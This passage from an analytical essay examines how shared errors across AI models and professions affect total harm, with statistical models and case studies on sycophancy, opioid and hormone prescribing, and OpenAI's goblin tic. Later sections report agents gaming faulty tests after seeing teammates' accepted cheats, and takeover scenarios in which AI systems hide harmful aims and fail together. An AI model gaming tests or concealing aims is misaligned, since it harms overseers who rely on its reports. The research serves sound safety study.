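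Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt will score high for similarity because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for this effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team collected human answers, so they can't tell whether people would choose a river less often.

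### Shared errors and different values

Chandak and colleagues found much more variety in the models' values. They labelled every option in VALUEPRISM by whether it promoted or violated four principles: autonomy (respect for the patient's wishes), doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They then estimated how much weight each model and each doctor gave to each principle, based on their choices.

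Chandak and colleagues then measured the distance between every pair of these profiles, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average was 0.100 among models and 0.114 among doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.064 to 0.040, so they found no sign that models vary less than doctors, though with only twelve models they could have missed a real difference. GPT‑5.2 gave autonomy 6.1% of its total weight, compared with 43.7% for the doctors as a group. Single percentages like these are unreliable, because when the researchers refitted the profiles with a second set of labels from doctors, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models.

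This is compatible with the findings on shared errors, because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that have a right answer. Models learn from much the same text, so a common misconception in it can lead many of them to the same wrong answer. In a dilemma with two defensible options, the text may not favor either one, and each developer's post-training would then have more influence on the answer.

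The models can differ from one another even though each one has near-zero entropy. If six models always recommend surgery and six always advise against it, each model has an entropy of 0 and the group has an entropy of 1. A patient benefits from these differences only by consulting more than one model.

Some models may be more sycophantic than others, since developers may weight approval differently. But if several companies train on similar ratings, their models are all under the same pressure to win approval, and a user who switches from one flattering assistant to another will probably get the same answer. On average, the eleven models in Cheng and colleagues' study endorsed users far more often than people did, which suggests that switching isn't a reliable remedy.

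### The choice of baseline

A claim that models agree too much needs a standard for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the conclusion depends on the standard chosen. Monoculture means that one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind, but researchers often also use the word for separate models that behave almost identically.

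Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, and all questions were equally hard, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 65% right. The models still average 80%, but both are now wrong on

½(0.05² + 0.35²) = 6.25%

of questions. That is over half as many again as the simple baseline predicts, although neither model has any influence on the other and they share no quirks.

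Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used and added question difficulty to the baseline. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated. The similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models to the comparison.

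Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the problem has no purely statistical fix. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, checking the result against several reasonable ones, and investigating when the results differ. In the larger leaderboard, which included many more developers, the models still formed clusters that seemed to match their developers, and Jo and colleagues conclude that it shows some monoculture.

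The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know whether shared training data causes shared errors should allow for how hard the questions are, but a user who wants a second opinion shouldn't, because a second wrong answer is equally useless whatever caused it. For a comparison with a profession, the natural baseline is practitioners who answer the same questions, since they find some questions hard too. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chen measured how often two human experts make the same mistake. Their results show that models are poor substitutes for independent advisers, but not that they are worse substitutes than two doctors from the same medical school.

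### One policy, different answers

Most of these studies give every model the same text. Real users write different things, and an assistant may also have a stored profile of them. To test the effect of such a profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make a claim, and gave the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph description of the user.

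The models agreed with users they should have corrected or questioned 6.97 percentage points more often when a matching profile came directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the matching profile from the message, the increase was 3.87 points.

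The message could matter even more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. The users were synthetic, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in practice. But they show that one policy can produce candid answers for some people and sycophantic answers for others, as a doctor might.

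This affects what a researcher should count. If two sisters each describe their quarrel to the same assistant and it tells each of them that she is right, a count of which sister it favored splits 1–1, and the entropy is 1, the highest possible. If the researcher instead records whether the assistant sided with the person typing, the result is 2–0 and the entropy is 0, which reveals a habit that the first count would miss.

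## Calculating what shared errors do to total harm

Advisers who all give the same answer may all be right, so similarity alone doesn't make one model more harmful than a profession. It does change how the harm clusters when the answer is wrong, and a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### A thousand advisers

Suppose 1,000 advisers each have the same number of clients and a 5% chance of adopting a harmful habit. They could be doctors, or 1,000 copies of one model. Let Xᵢ be 1 if adviser i adopts the habit and 0 if not, and let p be the chance of adopting it. The number of advisers with the habit is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, and its expected value is

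E[S] = Np

Expected values add whether or not the advisers are independent, so the expected total is the same, 50, for the doctors and for the copies. Correlation affects only the spread around 50.

Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). If every pair of advisers has correlation r, each pair has a covariance of rp(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the N variances plus the covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

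Var(S) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the whole effect of correlation. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, N/(1 + (N − 1)r). This is the number of fully independent advisers who would produce the same spread in the share of advisers with the habit.

| 1,000 advisers, p = 5% | Independent | r = 0.1 | One shared policy |
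|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number with the habit | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 69 | 218 |
| Effective number | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that two advisers both have it | 0.25% | 0.7% | 5% |

With independent doctors, the total is nearly always between 30 and 70. With one shared policy, there is a 95% chance that no copy has the habit and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do, so the total is never near 50.

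The means are equal only because p is assumed to be the same in every column. A developer that tests carefully might lower p from 5% to 1%, which would cut expected harm by four fifths. A developer that trains hard on user clicks could have a p far above 5%, because its model learns from pooled ratings. A difference in p can easily matter more than the effect of correlation.

### Small correlations in large groups

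As N grows, the effective number of advisers levels off near 1/r. At r = 0.1, 1,000 advisers are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and 600,000 are equivalent to 10.0. If a profession's members share textbooks, guidelines or a bonus scheme, its size gives much less protection than one might expect.

The same arithmetic applies to the users of one model. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of acquiring a bad habit, which then harms one user in ten. With a billion users, either nobody is harmed or about 100 million people are. The correlation between any two users' outcomes is only about 0.095, so someone comparing pairs of users would conclude that their outcomes were almost independent. Yet the average harm per user varies as much as it would with only about ten independent users.

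### When the spread matters

Whether errors are shared makes no difference to a person who asks only one adviser, since her risk is 5% in all three columns. It also matters little if the harm is small, grows in proportion to the number of people affected, and can be corrected afterwards, as when a chatbot's enthusiastic answers lead people to buy software they don't need and the seller refunds them.

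The spread matters more when harm grows faster than the number of people affected, perhaps because they all need the same scarce help. If the cost rises with the square of the number of bad advisers, the expected cost is proportional to

E[S²] = Var(S) + (Np)²

The expected harm is about 2,550 for independent advisers, 7,290 at r = 0.1 and 50,000 for one shared policy. The average number of bad advisers is 50 in all three cases, but the expected harm is nearly twenty times as high under one shared policy as under independence.

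For some kinds of damage, partly correlated errors can be more dangerous than a single shared policy. Suppose local clinics can cope with the clients of up to 100 bad advisers. Independent advisers practically never exceed that limit, and one shared policy exceeds it 5% of the time. At r = 0.1, the chance depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. Under a beta distribution, a common choice for uncertain proportions, it is about 16%, the highest of the three. If the clinics could cope with 500, the chance would be 0.06% at r = 0.1 and still 5% for one policy.

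Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause all the harm, as when carelessness on one ward starts an outbreak. In such cases, at least one of 1,000 independent advisers is almost certain to cause the harm, while a shared policy has a 95% chance of avoiding it.

A single policy also looks less like an all-or-nothing gamble if it could acquire many unrelated habits. With 100 possible habits and a 5% chance of acquiring each, it would acquire about five, give or take two. But habits that win approval may be related, since giving user ratings more weight could encourage many of them at once.

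The case against uniformity is clearest when the damage can't be undone. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in a year, a rate that would produce 20 in four years. If each had an independent 5% chance of introducing a bad habit, the chance of at least one would be 64%. If 1,000 independent advisers each faced the same 20 risks, about 640 would also pick up a bad habit at some point, so the expected harm is again equal. But about 360 never would, and their clients could help the others or at least show what good advice had looked like. If the developer can reverse the habit, the 64% chance means an occasional bad period, but if the damage is permanent, one bad update is enough to cause it.

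### Second opinions

The chance that two advisers both have the habit is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If a client's first adviser has the error, the chance that the second has it too is p + r(1 − p). That is 5% for independent advisers, 14.5% at r = 0.1 and 100% for two copies of one policy. At r = 0.4, roughly the correlation Chen measured between different providers' models, it would be 43%, so switching to another company's model would help a little more than half the time.

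When two advisers disagree, a client has a reason to check, even if the client can't tell whose opinion is better. Independent advisers disagree in 9.5% of pairs, and advisers correlated at r = 0.1 disagree in 8.6%. Copies of one policy never disagree about the habit, so a user who asks the same model twice may become more confident in bad advice.

How much this loss matters depends on how often people consult anyone else. A patient who waits three months for one appointment benefits little from the variety among doctors, while a chatbot user can ask another chatbot in a minute.

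### People failed by every system

Researchers on algorithmic monoculture call it systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures it by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For two advisers in the table above, this ratio is 1 under independence, 2.9 at r = 0.1 and 20 under one policy.

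The researchers tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. They trained models on German credit records and US census data for related tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different people's records in the same source. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio but hardly changed error rates, so someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the effect.

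Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In the language tests, the least adapted versions failed together most, as Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. In the image tests, models trained from scratch had a higher ratio than those built on a shared foundation model. Common origins alone therefore poorly predict how much two systems' errors will overlap.

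*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers of three commercial services, from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on each of eleven datasets of text, speech and faces. In every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, for example, the services' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

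When a service improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its corrections were for items that both rivals also got wrong, though such items made up 27% of what it could have corrected. In one comparison, Amazon's service began to read correctly 78 texts that all three services had misread, but began to misread 78 others that its rivals already got wrong. The people whom every service fails have the most to gain from a correction, because people failed by only one service can often switch to another.

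These are older systems that sort inputs into categories. The independence baseline also has the weakness that Jo and colleagues identified, which is that hard items make systems fail together. Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider that extreme, though it doesn't seem impossible.

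Their medical test is more useful here because it includes practitioners. Two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and biopsies established the correct answers. Relative to independence, the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. A patient in this sample would therefore have gained less from a second dermatologist than if the two dermatologists' errors had been independent. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicted, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two doctors and two models are a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that r is near zero for people.

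### When the number of jobs is fixed

Most arguments about monoculture concern hiring. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it wrongly marks down will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this overlooks the other candidates. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm, because the second employer can't hire the person the first one took and moves down the list.

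In a smaller example, three candidates apply to two firms, which hire one person each, in turn. If the firms share one ranking and every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If they rank separately, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third either way. People who expect polyculture to help are assuming that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which would mean more jobs under polyculture.

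Peng and Garg had reached the same conclusion about the total in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), using a model of many firms and applicants. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus random noise, which is identical at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. Applicants under polyculture get several chances at a lucky score, so the score needed for an offer rises until the number hired is the same as under monoculture.

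The shared ranking does change who gets the jobs. Under polyculture, as the number of firms grows, they hire almost exactly the best applicants, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, one bad score can shut out an excellent applicant. But an applicant who scores well gets offers from every firm and can take their favourite, so applicants on average end up at firms they like better. Some applicants have a higher chance of getting their first choice but also a higher chance of getting no job.

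Employers can lose from sharing an algorithm even if it is better than the ones they would use separately. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each choose between a private ranking and a more accurate public one. Each firm may do best to choose the public ranking whatever the other does, yet the two may hire weaker people in total than if both had used their private rankings. This can happen because two independent rankings together contain more information than a single, slightly more accurate one.

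Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture can recover that information by combining the rankings. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, with estimation errors of 0.5. They compared one shared estimate, separate estimates for each firm, and an ensemble in which every firm used the average of the separate estimates. The ensemble hired the best people in every case, separate estimates came close behind, and the single shared estimate came last. The harm from monoculture may therefore come more from having too little information than from making the decision in one place. They admit that an ensemble of hundreds of hiring managers might require every manager to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of the algorithm.

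### Advice has no fixed number of places

The reply that the number of jobs is fixed doesn't apply to advice. Rejecting one candidate opens a place for another, but flattering one user into a bad business plan doesn't free up a good answer for the next. All 1,000 clients can get good advice, or none can. The fixed threshold that Hedden and Raghavan reject as unrealistic for jobs describes advice quite well, because each answer is either good enough or not, regardless of how many others pass. For people who consult two advisers and can recognise the better answer, the chance of total failure is still 0.25% if the advisers err independently and 5% if they share one policy.

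Hedden and Raghavan concede the general point. Their example is film awards, which could all go to one actor if every jury used the same ranking. They expect competition to limit the damage even there, since nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. For hiring, they cite a result that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. A firm that could hire better people by looking elsewhere has a reason to do so. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

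This mechanism is much weaker for habits that win approval. An employer eventually finds out that it has hired badly, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies as better. A rival that offered more candid advice might lose users, and competition could then make the market more uniform.

The ensemble argument carries over in part. A language model learns from the writing of a great many people, and in that sense it already pools their judgement. But averaging removes only the errors that the contributors don't share. If N estimates each have an error variance of σ² and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

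σ²[r + (1 − r)/N]

With ten firms and the errors in the simulation, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 0.16 if the estimates are independent and 0.30 if they have a correlation of r = 0.3. At that correlation, adding more firms would never bring the error below 0.27. Averaging reduces mistakes that differ between firms, but if every firm leans towards pleasing the client, the average leans the same way, however many firms there are.

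### From a model's errors to people's judgement

People who ask a model for advice still make up their own minds, which could limit the damage from its errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events, to test whether AI errors had spread to human forecasters.

Three older models, GPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made forecasts on 568 questions that already had answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three advisers with that correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is 1/r, the limit as the number of such models grows.

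The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but did not measure human forecasters on the same questions. Taken at face value, those figures mean that even a very large human crowd would be equivalent to only 3 to 10 independent forecasters, compared with 1.3 for the models. That is a much smaller advantage than comparing thousands of people with three models would suggest.

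Spiro looked for influence on people in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models may both move towards the truth as news comes in. After allowing for that, the estimated pull was 0.023, meaning the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers. The 95% interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the pull could be zero or about three times the estimate.

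This is a weak test. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second reading came from early February 2023 at the earliest, when ChatGPT was two months old and the models whose influence Spiro was looking for didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced and scored on accuracy, so they are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot. We can infer very little from the result about someone who asks for marriage advice.

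Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's pattern of over- and underestimating across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern. This suggests that the models learned mistakes people were already making, though five topics are too few to establish it. If they did, a human second opinion is less independent of the model than it looks, and the model may repeat a misconception to a user who already holds it.

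### Failures that nobody could reverse

The same arithmetic appears in work on much larger risks from AI. Developers often use several layers of protection in case one fails, but Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Two checks that each miss 5% of dangerous outputs will together miss 0.25% if they are independent and 5% if they miss the same outputs. A developer that uses one language model to catch flattery in another should expect a result between these two cases.

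*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how shared failures could become a catastrophe. In this scenario, goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people, first displace goals that are hard to measure, such as helping them work out what is true. Approval pressure is a mild present-day case of this. Society then hands more and more work to AI systems that score well on the easy measures, and becomes less able to correct them.

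The more alarming half of the post is about systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. They would behave well as long as doing so brought them more influence. Christiano fears a point at which "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war or a cyberattack could then cause a few systems to fail, and the disruption would put others in situations unlike their training, where they would fail too.

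In this story r changes with conditions. The systems may look nearly independent in ordinary times and fail together in a crisis, so a correlation measured in ordinary times would be far too low. The table's calculation can't capture that because it assumes that no failure causes another.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. Ngo noted that humanity may already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that such failures don't need close coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Ngo thought much would depend on how powerful the systems were, since coordinating a takeover seems hard for systems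 about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for ones as powerful as countries. Neither had much evidence, and the post doesn't specify what the failing systems would be doing.

A related argument from 2020 is that advanced AI systems will probably all be safe or all be unsafe. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one. Competitors will imitate whatever worked, and developers will use each generation to help build the next. If the first such system had harmful aims and hid them, the others might well share those aims, and they could all wait to act until they were likely to succeed together. There might be no smaller failure first to serve as a warning. This is the table's right-hand column with no chance of recovery, which makes p for the first system extremely important.

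Critics replied that anyone who calls systems similar should specify how. Models with the same architecture, or even the same base model, may behave differently after developers fine-tune them for different jobs. Similar systems don't automatically cooperate either, just as people often don't. And a clumsy system might be caught trying to deceive its developers long before a capable one could succeed, which would give the warning that the argument rules out.

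The evidence on sycophancy can't settle this dispute because it doesn't show that a flattering model seeks influence. Huang and Cai's comparison of sibling models supports the critics on the narrower question of fine-tuning, since copying a base model didn't copy all its behaviors. But a developer that trained all its products on the same user ratings could make them alike again.

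## Estimating how fast a habit spreads

The calculations so far compare a profession and a model at a single moment. Over time, the harm from a rewarded habit also depends on three speeds: how fast a practitioner or model learns it, how fast it reaches the people they serve, and how fast it passes to later versions and other systems. These speeds can differ widely. For example, a chatbot's weights don't change between releases, but a new release can reach every user within days.

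A practitioner's new habit affects clients almost as soon as the practitioner learns it. A doctor who starts to prescribe more freely will do so from the next patient on, but only for their own patients. The habit therefore reaches the public about as fast as practitioners adopt it.

### The logistic curve

The simplest model of copying assumes that practitioners without a habit pick it up from those who have it. If s is the share who have it, then

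ds/dt = ks(1 − s)

where k is the growth rate. Growth is slow at first, because there are few people to copy, and slow at the end, because few are left to convert. The odds s/(1 − s) multiply by eᵏ every year, so the time it takes to get from a share s₀ to a share s₁ is

t = (1/k) × [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))]

At k = 0.5 a year, a habit takes 2 × ln(99)/0.5, or about 18 years, to spread from 1% to 99% of members. The rise from 1% to 10% takes almost five of those years.

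Practitioners can also learn the habit from their own ratings, without copying anyone. If 5% of those who lack it pick it up this way each year, the equation becomes ds/dt = (0.05 + ks)(1 − s), and the time falls from 18 years to about 12 and a half.

### Opioids in emergency departments

Habits can spread much more slowly in real professions. *Rising opioid prescribing in adult U.S. emergency department visits* (Mazer-Amirshahi, Mullins and colleagues, 2014) reports, from a national survey of American hospitals, that doctors prescribed opioids at 20.8% of adult emergency visits in 2001 and 31.0% in 2010. On the logistic scale that is a growth rate of about 0.06 a year, roughly an eighth of the rate in the example. The comparison is rough because the survey counts visits and can't separate doctors who started prescribing opioids from those who already did and prescribed more.

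Visits for painful conditions rose from 47.1% to 51.1% of the total, which explains little of the rise in opioid prescribing. That change alone would have raised prescribing only to about 22.6%. Patient ratings are one possible explanation for the rest. *By Default*, a study of opioid prescribing in emergency departments, cites the emphasis on pain relief in patient satisfaction surveys as a pressure to prescribe, but it also cites the pain-management standards of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Drug companies were also promoting opioids heavily in the same years.

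National totals can't separate these causes. The use of other painkillers hardly changed (26.2% of visits in 2001, 27.3% in 2010). Pressure to treat more pain would probably have increased their use too, so something seems to have favoured opioids in particular. Marketing would do that, but so would patients who gave better ratings for stronger drugs. To isolate the effect of ratings, a researcher would need to compare hospitals that introduced surveys at different times, or doctors whose pay depended on their scores with similar doctors whose pay didn't.

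The logistic curve also assumes that nobody gives up the habit, but doctors did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports in *QuickStats* (2020) that opioid use at emergency visits for pain rose from 37.4% in 2005 to 43.1% in 2010, then fell to 30.9% by 2017. *QuickStats* (2022) reports that among patients aged 18 to 44, it fell from 49.1% in 2010 to 21.3% in 2020.

### Hormone therapy after July 2002

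A profession can also change quickly. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with 16,608 participants, reported that combined hormone therapy for menopause raised the risk of breast cancer, heart attack, stroke and blood clots. American pharmacies had been filling about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) reports that prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell by 33%.

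*Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that 29.5% of postmenopausal American women were on hormone therapy in 2001–02 and 16.2% in 2003–04. That is a decline of about 0.39 a year on the logistic scale, more than six times as fast as the rise in opioids. *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea* lists similar drops in Australia, Britain, Spain and Canada.

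The news reached doctors and patients at the same time. Chew and Wu (2017) cite a study of six newspapers whose coverage of hormone therapy jumped from 11 articles a month to 197. They also cite a survey of 175 women who had stopped taking hormones, of whom 41.4% had acted on news reports and 19.7% on a doctor's advice. Much of the change apparently came from patients, and a doctor who went along with them was also pleasing them. Doctors still mostly favoured the therapy in 10 of the 19 later surveys that Chew and Wu examined, so prescribing may have changed faster than medical opinion.

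Less dramatic evidence had less effect. In Marin County, California, use of the combined therapy among white women fell by only 14% in the three years after an earlier trial in 1998, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. It then fell by 57.3% in the years after 2002. This faster decline may also have gone too far. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* points out that participants in the 2002 trial were 63 on average, and most were over ten years past menopause, so the results might not apply to younger women.

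Eighteen years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a profession takes to respond to alarming public news. It may be a better estimate for habits that win approval, such as agreeing with patients, because no single news event prompts every doctor to adopt them at once.

### Learning and release in a model

A model can learn a habit in one stage of training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Preference training can also sharply reduce a habit. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often models' advice overlooks the user's goal. In an earlier OLMo model, the rate of one form of this fault was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning,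 then fell to 13.8% after preference training.

The habit then reaches users only when an update is released. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks. The rollout itself can be very quick. The April 2025 update took two days.

Speed matters mainly because a faster spread exposes more people to the habit before someone removes it. Suppose 1% of a profession's members have a habit at the start, and it spreads along the logistic curve with k = 0.5. The last column of the table shows how long a model with as many clients as the profession would take to produce the same total exposure if the habit appeared in every relevant answer.

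| Years elapsed | Share of practitioners with the habit | Equivalent time for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 5 days |
| 5 | 11% | 11 weeks |
| 10 | 60% | 22 months |

A developer that removes the habit within three days does less harm than the profession does in its first year, but one that leaves it in place for two years does more harm than the profession does in ten years. The model's times are longer if the habit appears in only some answers. For example, five days becomes about seven weeks if it appears in one relevant answer in ten.

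### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is the fullest public account of a habit passing from one model version to the next. It explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After GPT‑5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rate, and the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

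Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT‑5.4, which was out by March 2026. A second analysis found most of them in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick, which had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

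The prompt explained some of this, but mentions of the creatures had become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

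The other third of goblin mentions occurred without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the prompt as training progressed. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. For example, using invented numbers, if training tripled the rate with the prompt from 1% to 3%, it might also have tripled the rate without it from 0.01% to 0.03%. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to mention creatures, which the prompt amplified.

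Some of the playful outputs that had earned a high reward mentioned goblins, and fine-tuning on outputs like these then reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT‑5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an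 exception for creatures that are clearly relevant.

The case shows that a reward meant for a small part of a product can change answers everywhere else, and that a habit can outlast the feature that produced it. It doesn't show that users like goblins or that approval spread them, because the reward came from personality training and not from user ratings. A reward built from thumbs-up clicks could plausibly spread a habit in the same way, because the mechanism doesn't depend on where the score came from.

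Flattery might spread less easily than mentions of goblins did, since other reward signals may count against it. It would also be harder to trace, because no single word identifies it. OpenAI could search for "goblin" and still took about four months to get from its first check to the cause.

### From one version to the next

How long a habit survives can be written as a simple recurrence. If hₙ is how often it appears in version n, then

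hₙ₊₁ = a·hₙ + b

where a is the fraction that carries over through reused outputs and b is what the rewards add. Suppose the developer removes the reward, so that b = 0. With a = 0.5, the habit shrinks to a sixteenth of its original level after four versions. With a above 1, it keeps growing with no reward at all. The goblin case can't tell us a, because GPT‑5.5 probably trained with the faulty reward as well as on the old outputs.

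Habits can also spread from one company's models to another's, even if the second company collects no ratings of its own. One part of OLMo 3's preference training used 125,000 pairs of answers from another developer's models. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers, and a tiny one wrote the rejected answers. Training on those pairs alone made OLMo more sycophantic than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

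### From agent to agent

Habits can also spread among models while they work, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), counting each working session as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

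When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the work was labelled. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. That is a logistic growth rate of about 0.41 per round, close to the 0.5 per year in the profession example. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those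 without one.

The models' weights never changed in these experiments. Each agent received the shared record as part of its input, and identical agents tended to respond to it in the same way. Different models responded differently. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT‑4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT‑5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

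This kind of spread also seems to fade quickly outside the shared context. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Every task was a programming problem, and four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT‑5.6 Luna. Two people chatting with the same assistant normally share no record, so the danger is greater for teams of agents than for ordinary advice. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that enter a later model's training data would have a lasting effect.

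### From models to people

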